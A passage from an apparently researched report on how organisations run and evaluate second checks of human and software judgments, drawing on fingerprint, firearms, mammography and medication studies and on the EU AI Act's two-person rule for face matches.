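| Recall every disagreement | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% |
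| Arbitrate low-suspicion disagreements | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% |
| Arbitrate every disagreement | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% |

The narrower rule would have avoided about 30 recalls for each cancer it missed, compared with about 17 if the third reader had judged every disagreement. The figure of 30 is uncertain because it depends on fewer than ten missed cancers, but the principle is sensible. A checker who strongly suspects an error should be able to stop an output without anyone else's agreement, while a weak doubt can go to arbitration. This requires checkers to record how serious their objection is.

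Hackney and colleagues reviewed 26 papers and found none that directly compared how accurately single arbiters and groups settle disputed cases. Some British centres preferred groups because they believed groups would miss fewer cancers, but the reviewers found no evidence of this. Indirect comparisons conflict. In a Dutch test, groups referred 73.8% of cases and single arbiters referred 52.7%. In older British screening data, programmes that used consensus had a lower recall rate than those that used arbitration, but they also found fewer cancers.

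An organisation can also combine discussion with a panel. Hackney and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch study in which the two readers settled 45% of their disagreements by discussion and sent the other 55% to a panel. The panel recalled a woman if any member thought it necessary, which probably led to more recalls than a majority vote would have.

The arbiter can work blind or see both answers. A blind arbiter gives a third independent reading but may overlook the detail that caused the dispute. An arbiter who sees both answers can check that detail directly. Two opposite answers from equally reliable people give her no reason to favour either, so she is less likely to copy an answer than Lind was when Lind saw only Reyes's. Showing her names and ranks increases the risk again, because she may side with the more senior colleague. She can get most of the benefit of both approaches by examining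 the item blind first and then reading the two sets of reasons without names.

### Two years of disputes in Houston

*Latent Fingerprint Processing* (Kelley, Murrie and colleagues, 2016) is a rare account of how a working laboratory settles disagreements. It covers two years of fingerprint cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center, 2,536 in all, and does not separate out candidates proposed by database software. The laboratory generally verified every conclusion in violent crimes but only identifications in property crimes, so 56% of cases had no verification.

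Verifiers agreed with the first examiner in 93% of the cases they checked. The other 82 cases, with 132 disputed prints, went to consultation, where the two examiners discuss their reasons. The verifier's conclusion prevailed 72% of the time and the first examiner's 28%. The breakdown by print shows a change in 105 of the 132 (80%), so the two figures were evidently counted differently.

| First examiner's conclusion | Disputed prints | Changed in consultation |
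|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 38 | 37 |
| Inconclusive | 24 | 22 |
| Identification | 27 | 14 |
| Print has no value for comparison | 21 | 18 |
| Print has value for comparison | 22 | 14 |

Disputed exclusions were almost always changed, 22 of them to identifications, probably because a verifier who has found a match can show her colleague the corresponding features. When a verifier doubted an identification, the first examiner could also point to matching features, and the identification stood about half the time. In those disputes the verifier had answered "inconclusive", which is easier to argue against than a definite exclusion.

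These were real cases, so the numbers show who prevailed, not who was right. The laboratory had not yet started its planned blind verification, and verifiers who know the first answer may object only when they are fairly sure. If so, blind verifiers would start more disputes and win a smaller share of them.

Among the 12 examiners, the share of decisions that changed in consultation ranged from 33% to 95%. Some examiners may have made more mistakes, while others may have given way more easily. A laboratory could find out which by giving examiners disputed items with known answers.

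*Resolving Latent Conflict* (Rairden, Garrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a process in which a supervisor or the section's examiners as a group decide what to report if consultation fails. Only eight cases, with ten prints in total, went that far. The conclusion changed for five of the ten prints.

### The cost of caution

Rairden and Mozayani, in *Study in Latent Print Conflict Management*, surveyed fingerprint examiners about their laboratories' rules for disputed prints. Of the 47 who responded, 72% said their policy favoured the conservative result, meaning that the laboratory reports a disputed print as inconclusive or of no value, and 13% said it favoured a definite result. The survey went to about 700 people, so those who answered may not be typical.

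This rule protects suspects from disputed identifications, but it also discards correct ones. In Houston, 67 disputes were between "inconclusive" and a definite answer, and 36 of them ended with the definite answer, including 25 identifications. A laboratory that always chose the more cautious answer would have reported all 36 as inconclusive. Nobody knows how many of those definite answers were right, but it would be surprising if most were wrong.

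In *Disagreements in Technical Work*, a presentation on the FBI's fingerprint units, Gische and Thompson also object that the rule "hides errors". If one examiner identifies the wrong man and another answers "inconclusive", the laboratory can report "inconclusive" without asking whether the first examiner made a mistake. They warn too that conclusions become more conservative over time.

The FBI had previously sent unresolved disputes up the management chain, and two reached the laboratory's director. Gische and Thompson considered this process adversarial because it made two examiners defend their opinions when nobody could establish the right answer. It may also have made the examiners more committed to their first conclusions.

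Under the new procedure, the two examiners still meet first. If they cannot agree, a technical leader gives the images to three other examiners, who each mark the prints blind and try not to form a conclusion before they meet. The panel can recommend more than one conclusion and does not have to be unanimous. The technical leader hears the panel's reasons, reveals further information in stages and decides what to report. The FBI used the procedure three times in a year, and participants liked it. Three uses are too few to show whether it produces better answers, and a panel of this size would be too expensive for routine disputes.

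### A worked disagreement

In another invented case, face-recognition software suggests that a woman is the person who stole from a pharmacy. Officers Reyes and Lind check the match without seeing the software's score or each other's answers. If their locked answers differ, the coordinator gives each officer the other's reasons. Each may then revise their answer, but only in a new entry.

The two officers still disagree, so the coordinator sends the images to Haddad, an officer on another team. Haddad enters a first answer after seeing only the images. The coordinator then shows her the two sets of typed reasons, labelled A and B in random order. The coordinator removes the officers' names, ranks and confidence ratings, because Haddad cannot know how reliable either officer's confidence is.

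| Step | Officer and material | Entry | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reyes, images only | "Same person", 70% sure. Both faces have a mole on the left cheek. | None |
| 1 | Lind, images only | "Different people", 80% sure. The mole is closer to the mouth in the still. | None |
| 2 | Reyes, Lind's reasons | "Same person", 55% sure. Her head is turned, which could make the mole look closer. | Less confident |
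| 2 | Lind, Reyes's reasons | "Different people", 80% sure. The turn is too slight to explain the difference. | None |
| 3 | Haddad, images only | "Cannot tell". The mole is in both images, but the angles differ. | None |
| 4 | Haddad, reasons A and B | Requested another frame from the camera. The woman faces forward, and the mole is clearly closer to the mouth than in the photograph. "Different people". | Answer changed because of the new frame |

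The force drops the lead. It would have done so at step 1 if one officer's objection were enough, but it would have pursued an innocent woman if both officers had to object. If it had reported the most cautious conclusion, it would have recorded "cannot tell", and nobody would have asked for the frame that settled the question. The force also needs a rule for disputes that Haddad cannot settle. Because a wrongful arrest is so serious, in such a dispute it should not treat the woman as a suspect based on the match.

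If Haddad receives only disputed files, she will know before opening one that somebody objected. Rairden and Mozayani ask whether a check can be blind in these circumstances. As in blind verification, the coordinator can mix in other files, in this case some on which both officers agreed. This takes more of Haddad's time but gives her a chance to find errors that both officers made. In Norway, the radiologists also discussed the cases that both had flagged, and cleared 23% of them.

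The final report should record that the officers disagreed and how the force settled the dispute. The FBI's sample wording, for example, states that a panel reached the result after two examiners disagreed. In Rairden and Mozayani's survey, 81% of respondents said their laboratory's reports would not mention such a disagreement.

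## How to tell whether the second check is working

Two checkers may rarely disagree because the items are easy, because both checkers are good, or because the second is copying the first. A manager therefore can't tell from a low rate of disagreement alone whether the second check is working.

Agreement is hard to interpret when most outputs are right. If Reyes and Lind each approved 98% of matches at random, without opening the images, they would still agree on 96% of them (0.98² + 0.02²). Cohen's kappa, the measure used in the Scottish mammogram study, corrects for chance and would be about 0 for them. But kappa is high both for two good checkers and for one good checker followed by someone who copies their answers. To tell these cases apart, the organisation has to change something about the check and see what happens.

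| Why the checkers agree | Planted errors that the first checker appears to have approved | Random sample checked blind | Time per item | The two people swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The items are easy | Second checker catches the easy ones | Agreement stays high | Short | No change |
| Both checkers are good | Second checker catches most, including hard ones | Agreement stays high | Longer on hard items | No change |
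| The second checker copies | Second checker misses most | Agreement falls | Often short, even on hard items | Agreement changes if one copies more than the other |

### Double checks on a children's ward

Medication checks show how misleading the records can be. In 2021 Johanna Westbrook and colleagues published a study of nine wards in a children's hospital in Sydney, where nurses checked doses that a colleague was about to give, not automated output. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

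Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 doses and told nurses not to give each other details that might suggest the answer. Nurses followed that rule for 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5% of the doses, one nurse gave the other such details. For the remaining 6.5%, the nurses did only part of the check or none of it. Counting only whether two nurses took part would have made compliance look excellent.

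Among these doses, the nurses made 72 errors per 100 with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so primed checks may have had a modest benefit that the study could not detect. The nurses did too few independent checks for the study to show whether those work.

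When the policy let nurses choose, they double-checked 26% of doses, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for help. They may also have chosen doses that differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors over 40 months. That result is reassuring only if the unit had another reliable way to find errors.

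Other research suggests that the Sydney hospital was not unusual. The systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* notes that a documented check was not necessarily independent. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's units where nurses primed each other because they had to provide two signatures. The researchers called this process "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole procedure for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

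Asking the checkers gives some warning that a second check isn't working. In the survey *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28% of nurses agreed that the double check was often a superficial routine, and nearly half said that two colleagues sometimes made the same error. But checkers, like the dermatopathologists, may not notice when they are copying.

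### Blind samples, swapped places and time

A random blind sample directly tests for copying. Suppose Reyes and Lind disagree on 2% of matches under open verification. The force picks 200 matches at random, hides Reyes's answers from Lind, and finds that the officers disagree on 16, or 8%. If seeing his answers made no difference, they would have disagreed on about 4. So about three in four disagreements disappear when Lind can see Reyes's answers, much as most did under open verification in the Dutch firearms cases. A third officer should examine all 16, because some may be Reyes's errors and others Lind's.

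The sample has to be random, as figures from the Houston Forensic Science Center show. Eight of its first 40 blind firearms verifications led to a consultation. In the planted firearms cases described below, second examiners normally saw the first conclusion, and the laboratory recorded only one consultation over differing conclusions after it introduced a formal policy in 2018. Copying could explain the difference, but managers chose the cases for blind verification and may have picked difficult ones. The examiners also knew which verifications were blind, so they may have taken more care with them.

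If officers agree equally often in blind and open checks, copying probably doesn't explain their agreement. Both could still be following the software's score, so the force should run another blind sample with the score hidden too.

An easier test is to swap the order in which the officers check matches. As in the Scottish study, order should not matter if each judges alone. Suppose they agree on 98% of matches when Lind goes second but 91% when Reyes does. Lind probably follows Reyes more than he follows her, provided the force assigned the matches at random. The test cannot detect copying if the officers defer to each other equally, because they will then agree equally often in either order.

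Having the same people work under both single and double checking can also reveal a loss of effort. In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (2026), a randomised trial, Westbrook's team put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through simulated drug rounds with 640 chances to catch an error. Each pair worked under both designs. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had done as well as a single checker, and their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have caught about 89%, so they achieved only about half of the possible gain.

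Social loafing explains part of the shortfall. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. With double checks, experienced nurses caught 82.5% of errors, up from 63.2%, but early-career nurses showed no clear improvement. First checkers did not reduce their effort in the Berlin experiments on checks made one after another, but an organisation should test its own first checkers before relying on that result.

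Westbrook's 2026 article says that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This figure must refer to individual nurses, because the pairs caught more errors overall. The pairs took about five minutes longer for each set of medications.

A very short time per item can show that the second check is bad. If Lind approves a match after two seconds, she has hardly looked at it. But a long time doesn't confirm that the check is good, because it may still not be independent. The second nurse in the Sydney study spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double check, and nearly all of those checks were primed.

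Comparing Lind's times under different conditions is more useful. If she spends 40 seconds on a match when Reyes's answer is hidden and 8 seconds when she can see it, she is probably relying on his form. If she is just fast, her times will be short in both conditions. She should also take longer over a blurred still than a clear one. For these comparisons, the software must record when she opens each image and when she answers, but it cannot record whether she was paying attention.

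### Planted errors

None of these tests measures how many errors the check catches. To measure that, the organisation can plant errors, for example by pairing a custody photograph with a still of a different man.

To test an open second checker, the coordinator also has to supply a wrong first answer. If the false match just enters the queue, Reyes may reject it, and nobody will learn how Lind would have responded to seeing Reyes's approval. The coordinator can attach a prepared form in Reyes's name, marked "same person". Reyes should know about the exercise and agree to the use of his name, since his colleagues will otherwise think he made the mistake.

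If both officers work blind, they can receive the same planted items without a prepared form, and the force can measure the correlation between their misses directly. If each officer misses 10 of 100 planted errors, including 4 that both miss, the formula given earlier for the joint miss rate gives r = (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33.

A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how well the second checker performs. If Lind, the second checker, catches 18 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If she catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. The results also apply only to errors like the planted ones, and the real errors that nobody notices may be harder to catch.

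### Planted firearms cases in Houston

The Houston laboratory has published unusually detailed results from planted cases, in which its blind quality-control programme submits mock evidence as if it came from real crimes. This differs from blind verification because neither examiner is supposed to know that the case is a test. No software proposed matches in the firearms cases.

*Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 cases reported between December 2015 and June 2021. The laboratory knew the correct answer for 558 of the resulting determinations. Examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun, but they answered "inconclusive" 225 times (40.3%).

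| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 |

In the other 29 determinations, the examiners recognised that the items were unsuitable for comparison. Bullets caused most of the uncertainty, with 61.8% of bullet comparisons inconclusive, compared with 21.5% for cartridge cases. The laboratory had deliberately included difficult items, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary work. The laboratory did not count inconclusive answers as errors. An organisation that plants errors needs to decide in advance how to score "cannot tell", because a checker who always gives that answer will never make a false match.

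The absence of wrong answers is encouraging, but it does not show that they are extremely rare. If examiners falsely matched 2% of items from different guns, a set of 143 comparisons would still contain no false matches about one time in eighteen. The uncertainty is even greater because the same bullet or cartridge case often appeared in several comparisons.

The programme also provides little evidence about the second check. The published results are the conclusions both examiners agreed on, and there is no record of a second examiner correcting a false match. There may have been no false matches to correct. In the one recorded consultation over differing conclusions, the first examiner had called two bullets inconclusive and the second had correctly identified them as coming from the same gun. They settled on "inconclusive", and the section manager accepted this because the bullets were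 stretched and distorted.

### How to keep planted cases unnoticed

People may work differently when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* cites a 1977 study that sent laboratories both declared and disguised test samples, and the laboratories made more errors of both kinds on the disguised ones. Undark (2026) quotes Peter Stout of the Houston laboratory as saying that "something different" seems to happen when examiners know about a test. An examiner who suspects a test can also answer "inconclusive" to avoid risking an error.

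The Houston laboratory completed 861 planted cases across all its sections by the end of 2018, and its staff recognized 51 of them as planted. Firearms examiners recognized 3 of 25. The published total of 901 also includes 40 blind verifications, which the laboratory never disguised.

Staff recognised the test cases from small details. Some forms had unusually neat handwriting, and several blood-test kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another thought the fired evidence looked "too clean". A fingerprint analyst noticed prints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold it. In another case, the custody record showed that the quality division had handled the evidence.

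The staff who prepared the cases learned to write messily, sometimes with the wrong hand. They used guns that the police were about to destroy, and marked the bullets with ink visible only under ultraviolet light to tell later which gun had fired each one. Police officers let the staff submit requests in the officers' names, and the staff told each officer about the request in case an examiner called with questions. The laboratory offered a gift card to anyone who correctly spotted one of these cases, and charged a dollar for a wrong guess, to learn what made the cases recognizable.

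Outsiders can prepare the cases instead. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, describes how the Dutch police, under a university's supervision, submitted 21 cartridge-case tests to the national forensic institute in 2015 and 2016 as if they were real cases.

A planted face match should likewise arrive through the usual system, with a plausible score, image quality and case number. If every planted score is 0.91, or every planted file arrives on a Monday, officers will notice. The coordinator also has to stop the match before anyone acts on it. Houston took a similar precaution by keeping its planted fingerprints out of state and national databases.

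The programme needs staff time more than materials. Houston's firearms section spent nothing on supplies for its planted cases, but the laboratory estimated that a programme covering all its sections needs at least two full-time employees. The laboratory aims to plant cases equal to about 5% of its normal workload. At that rate, a force that checks 2,000 matches a year would have 100 planted items, enough to give a useful estimate for the whole team but not for each officer.

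Staff may accept the tests more readily than managers expect. Gardner and Neuman (2023), in *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners and found that those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them more positively than the others did. Experience with the tests may have improved examiners' opinions of them, or laboratories with receptive staff may have been more likely to start testing. If the organisation uses the results for individual feedback, it can tell checkers that it plants errors without revealing which items they are.

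### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors show how well people check, but not how many real errors remain. Capture-recapture estimates that number from the overlap between two checkers' findings. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose Reyes finds 40 wrong matches in a batch and Lind, working blind, finds 35. They have 28 in common. Lind therefore found 70% of the errors that Reyes found. If she also found 70% of all the errors, her 35 imply a total of 50:

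Total errors = A × B / both = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together they found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different errors, so about 3 remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the number remaining could plausibly be anything from 0 to about 7 by chance.

Suppose that Lind can see Reyes's findings and copies most of them. Reyes finds 40 errors and Lind reports 38, of which 36 are the same. The estimated total is 40 × 38 / 36, or about 42, which is also the number of different errors they found between them, so the check looks almost complete. If the batch really contains 50 errors, 8 remain, more than when Lind worked blind.

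The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both people checked the same items, and nobody added or corrected errors between the two checks.
- Every reported error is real, and the organisation can tell when two reports concern the same error.
- Finding an error did not make either checker more or less likely to find the same one as the other.
- The errors are about equally easy to find.

To use this formula, the organisation needs only three totals: the errors found by the first checker alone, by the second alone and by both. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), it does not matter how these errors are spread across the items. The organisation cannot use the formula without a record of the overlap.

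The last assumption fails when some errors are harder to find than others, even if both checkers are blind. In the earlier example of easy and hard errors, each checker would find 895 of the 1,000 errors, including about 828 that both would find. The formula gives a total of 967. The checkers would find 962 between them, so only about 5 errors would seem to remain, but the true number is 38. The formula's total is too low because both checkers find many of the same easy errors, which increases the overlap.

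A Dutch breast screening study by Coolen and colleagues suggests how large this mistake can be. First readers caught 616 cancers, and blind second readers caught another 82. If the second readers also caught 616 in total, both groups caught 534 of the same cancers, and the formula would estimate that about 13 were missed. The actual number was 168. Some of those cancers were not yet visible, but the formula would probably still have greatly overstated the share of cancers the programme caught.

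The estimate can also be too high. If Reyes concentrates on eyes and Lind on ears, they will find different errors, and the small overlap will suggest that many more remain than really do.

If the force can recognise hard items in advance, for example by image quality, it can estimate the errors in each group separately. In the example of 1,000 errors, this would give the correct totals of 900 easy and 100 hard errors. But real categories rarely separate easy items from hard ones so completely, and a small group may have too few shared findings for a reliable estimate.

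Software engineers use the method to estimate how many bugs remain in a program, and they have developed versions that relax its assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts these versions by whether they allow bugs to vary in how hard they are to find and testers to vary in ability. In its worked example, six samples of test reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one sample each. The estimated total was 24.

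These versions need more data than two checkers usually provide. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. An organisation with two checkers can treat the simple estimate as a warning when it is high, but should not take a low estimate as proof that few errors remain.

The force can also test the estimate on planted errors. If it hides 50 errors in a batch and the formula, applied only to those, gives a total of 42, the formula is underestimating by 8. It will probably underestimate the real errors too, and by more if they are harder to find than the planted ones.

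## What laws and professional standards require

Laws and professional standards require some organisations to run a second check. Most of these rules specify how many people must check more clearly than what the second person may know, so approval without a real check can sometimes satisfy them.

### Two people for each face match

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a rule for cases like that of Reyes and Lind. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as amended up to July 2026, bars an organisation from acting on the software's identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both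 need the necessary competence, training and authority, so Lind would probably not count if she were a trainee whom the force did not allow to contradict Reyes.

Article 14 governs how companies design these systems, so the supplier has to build the safeguard into the software or specify measures for the customer to apply. For example, the software could withhold a suspect's name until two officers have logged in and approved the match.

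The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force must follow the rule unless such a law exists, in which case one officer's approval can be enough, although the officer must still be able to override the software. A stadium operator cannot use the exception. The second check may therefore be missing in the settings where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

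The paragraph has no procedure for disagreements. If Reyes approves a match and Lind rejects it, only one person has confirmed it and the force cannot act. But the text does not rule out asking a third officer, whose approval would bring the total to two. If each officer approves 10% of wrong matches and their errors are independent, two officers will both approve 1% of them. Asking a third officer whenever the first two disagree raises the share with two approvals to 2.8%.

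### Whether "separately" means blind

The Act does not define "separately", but recital 73 gives some guidance. Recitals help explain how to interpret an EU law but impose no duties of their own. In the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection company, the two people may come from one or more organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Under the recital, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

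A lawyer could argue from the word "separately" that the rule requires blind verification. The Act already requires two people, so "separately" must add something, and a person who copies a colleague's answer has not verified anything separately. The lawyer could also cite the recital, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, which calls the rule an "enhanced" form of human oversight, since copying an answer hardly enhances oversight.

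A lawyer who thinks open verification is enough could reply that "separately" already serves a purpose by stopping two officers from entering one joint decision. Article 14 names automation bias, so the lawmakers were thinking about undue influence, yet they did not tell organisations to hide the first person's answer. They also allowed the operator to be one of the two checkers and suggested that log entries could be sufficient evidence.

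The second argument fits the recital better, but it makes the rule easy to satisfy without a real second check. If Lind clicks "approve" two seconds after Reyes, the log will show two verifications by two people.

Blind verification would satisfy both interpretations, and software can easily hide Reyes's entry until Lind has locked hers. Deciding which matches to send her is harder. The rule requires a second approval only for matches that the force wants to act on, so the system with the fewest checks would send her only those Reyes had approved, which would let her guess his answer. In the earlier example, her own impression could change her answer only if she received more than one rejected match for every seven approved ones. That would add at least 14% to her workload, which some organisations might consider unnecessary.

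### When the duty starts

Under the Act's original timetable, the two-person rule would have applied from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published amendments to the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Lawmakers explained that delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the rules for this group of systems start no later than 2 December 2027. The final start date is in Article 113 of the amended Act, and organisations should check it there because many published timelines predate the amendments.

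The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The European Commission's short summary of the article, which is not legally binding, refers to verification by at least two competent individuals but omits the word "separately", so it does not help to choose between the two interpretations. An organisation that plans to rely on open verification should first check whether the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems define "separately".

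### The US fingerprint recommendation

The US recommendation on verifying fingerprint conclusions, known as ASB 144, deals with visibility directly. It advises laboratories to have a policy on when they require blind verification, and lists situations that the policy should cover. OSAC's 2019 draft named five:

- A database search has led to a single identification of a person.
- The case is high-profile.
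- The print or the comparison is complex, for instance because the print is distorted.
- The identification depends on several prints together, none of which would be enough alone.
- Two examiners have reached different conclusions and a third is examining the print.

The AAFS Standards Board removed the last of these after the first round of comments and kept the others. Laboratories can use open verification when none of them applies.

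Identifications from a database search also call for "enhanced" verification, because the search may return a misleadingly similar print. But a laboratory can meet this standard by using several verifiers instead of a blind one. If each verifier sees the earlier answers, the result may be an informational cascade, in which later verifiers follow the first opinion instead of forming their own.

In 2022, the AAFS Standards Board published ASB 144, which only recommended verification, even for identifications. One commenter had asked the board to require verification of identifications, as virtually all forensic laboratories considered it critically important. The board refused because it had approved the document as a best practice recommendation, not a standard.

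The question came up again after publication, when the document went to OSAC, a group at the US standards agency NIST, for inclusion in a public registry. One person abstained from the vote on the resulting addendum, complaining that OSAC had been able to comment after the public no longer could. The AAFS Standards Board replied that any expert may comment on a published document, and that the addendum had its own public comment period. Under the board's 2023 draft of the addendum, laboratories "shall" verify every identification and "should" verify other conclusions. The draft made the rule on second checkers stricter but did not change the advice on blind verification. The board published the addendum in June 2024.

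A footnote in the draft exempts laboratories from verifying every candidate that a database search returns. The exemption is practical because a search can return many candidates, but it means a second examiner may never see a correct candidate whom the first overlooked.

### The dispute over blind verification

OSAC's draft treated open verification as the normal method and blind verification as something a laboratory might choose in particular cases. One commenter proposed that laboratories should always verify identifications blind, to reduce the risk of wrongful convictions, but could use open verification for clear exclusions. Others wanted the AAFS Standards Board to prohibit open verification. They objected that using blind checks only in serious cases would give less protection to people accused of minor crimes and would reveal to the verifier that a case was serious.

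The board's manual defines a best practice recommendation as the optimal way to do something. One commenter argued that, by this definition, a laboratory that cannot do blind verification should not be able to claim that it follows best practice.

On the other side, one commenter warned that blind verification would slow casework and increase backlogs, and pointed out that every case involves a victim waiting for justice. Another doubted that many agencies had the resources to verify all their exclusions even without blinding. In the second round, a commenter told the AAFS Standards Board that a long list of situations requiring blind verification could be self-defeating, because ASB 144 allows laboratories to weigh the benefits of blind verification against the extra time, and those with too many qualifying cases would decide that it took too long. The commenter suggested narrowing the list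 so that a single identification, whether from a database search or a manual comparison, would need a blind check only if the print was complex.

That proposal deserved more attention than it received. Another commenter noted that a clear print with a hundred matching features carries little risk of error. Checking such a print blind takes time that a laboratory could spend on a distorted one. In the first round, the board called such limits too prescriptive and left them to each laboratory.

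The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. One critic cited the finding by Ulery and colleagues that a different examiner would catch more wrong exclusions than the original examiner did on a second look. But that study didn't compare blind verification with open verification, so it cannot show that blind verification is better. Opponents of blinding were right that no published fingerprint study had settled the matter, but no study had shown that open verification, which they wanted to keep, was better either.

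The board chose a compromise that gave neither side what it wanted. It deleted the sentence treating open verification as the default and added a note advising laboratories to avoid policies that let blind verifiers infer the first decision. It refused to ban open verification and told the critics that the document already covered the advantages of blinding. Yet it had also deleted a sentence about research on those advantages, saying the document should focus on recommendations rather than the support for them. When one commenter called it "scary" to balance quality against time, the board answered that accreditation now follows a risk-based approach and that lack of time is a real concern.

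The argument continued over a companion document, ASB's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Resolution of Conflicts in Friction Ridge Examination* (2022), known as ASB 142. A commenter objected that it offered blind verification as a way to resolve conflicts when it should be the default. ASB replied that this was a matter for ASB 144. In 2025, OSAC still lacked published research on the costs and benefits of blind verification. It wrote that good results might lead it to replace "should" with "shall" in its own documents.

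### The UK code

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025) has legal force. Its fingerprint section allows verification to be "blind or open", provided that each laboratory defines when it uses each method. A later clause requires laboratories to have a procedure for checking critical findings, and this procedure must include "an element of blind checking". The code's section on video analysis describes a critical finding as one that has a significant effect on the expert's opinion and that the laboratory cannot repeat, or on which another qualified person might disagree. Many fingerprint identifications would meet that description.

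The fingerprint section does not specify how large the blind element must be. A laboratory could hide the first conclusion from the checker in a small share of its checks and argue that it had complied.

The code is more precise about cell site analysis, in which experts use phone records and radio masts to assess where a phone might have been. A colleague can check a finding openly if objective data fully support it. If the finding depends on the expert's experience, as when an expert gives an opinion on the area a mast covered without having measured it, the laboratory has to consider a blind check, and must do one if no other substantive check exists for that finding. This distinction would also work well for software output. A second person could openly check that an officer copied a case number correctly, but should judge the resemblance between two faces blind.

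Under the cell site rules, one colleague can carry out both checks if she finishes the blind part before she sees the report. This also answers part of the objection about staffing, because the laboratory needs extra time from her but not an extra person.

Under the code, if fingerprint examiners disagree, the laboratory must record what each of them observed and concluded, and how they reached an agreed outcome. Its report must also state that records of the disagreement exist. This would be a change for most laboratories in Rairden and Mozayani's survey, whose reports would not mention a dispute. The code is less strict about the influence of software. It lets examiners verify database results on screen if they keep an audit trail, whereas the FBI stopped giving blind verifiers images from the database screen after the Mayfield error.

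This version of the code took effect on 2 October 2025, according to *Forensic Science Regulator Code of Practice*, a bulletin from UKAS, the national accreditation body. It changed the rules on checking fingerprints, but by March 2026 only one police force had completed the move to it, according to the Fingerprint Quality Standards Specialist Group's *Note of the meeting held on 17 March 2026* (2026). The Regulator was already planning a third version.

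### European breast screening

European screening guidance once recommended blinding but now suggests it only for research. The European Commission's 2019 evidence review compared single reading with any double reading, blind or open, in which the readers settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration.

The review found that double reading detected 83% of cancers and single reading 75%, or about one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened. Ten panel members called this benefit small, nine called it moderate and one abstained. The accuracy figures came from three studies, all using film instead of digital images. The panel thought that the lack of true blinding in one of them had probably made double reading look less useful than it is.

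These results support having a second reader but cannot show whether that reader should be blind, because the review did not compare blind with open reading. The panel paid more attention to skill, noting that double reading helps more when the readers are less experienced, and that it increases recalls and false alarms when both read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

### What each text requires

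A checker who approves output without looking at it would break the rules on proper examination in the AI Act, ASB 144 and the UK code. The last column shows where the required records could still look complete after such an approval.

| Text | Number of checkers | Visibility of the first decision | Disagreements | Records | Where a rubber stamp could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two, possibly including the operator | "Separately", with no definition | No action without two confirmations; no rule on asking a third person | Automatic logs could be enough | Anywhere, if the law allows open verification |
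| ASB 144, with the 2023 draft of its addendum | A second examiner, compulsory for identifications | Blind in listed situations; otherwise open verification is acceptable | Conflict resolution, described in ASB 142 | Notes made at the time of verification; each examiner's conclusion if a group decides | In open verification, including "enhanced" checks by several open verifiers |
| UK code, fingerprints | A second examiner when the laboratory's procedure requires verification | Blind or open, but checks of critical findings need a blind element | A documented procedure; the report must declare the dispute | Date and author of each entry; every examiner's findings in a dispute | In open verification, and in most critical checks if the blind element is small |
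| European screening guideline | Two readers | Blind or open | Consensus or arbitration | Not part of the question on double reading | Wherever the second reader can see the first opinion |
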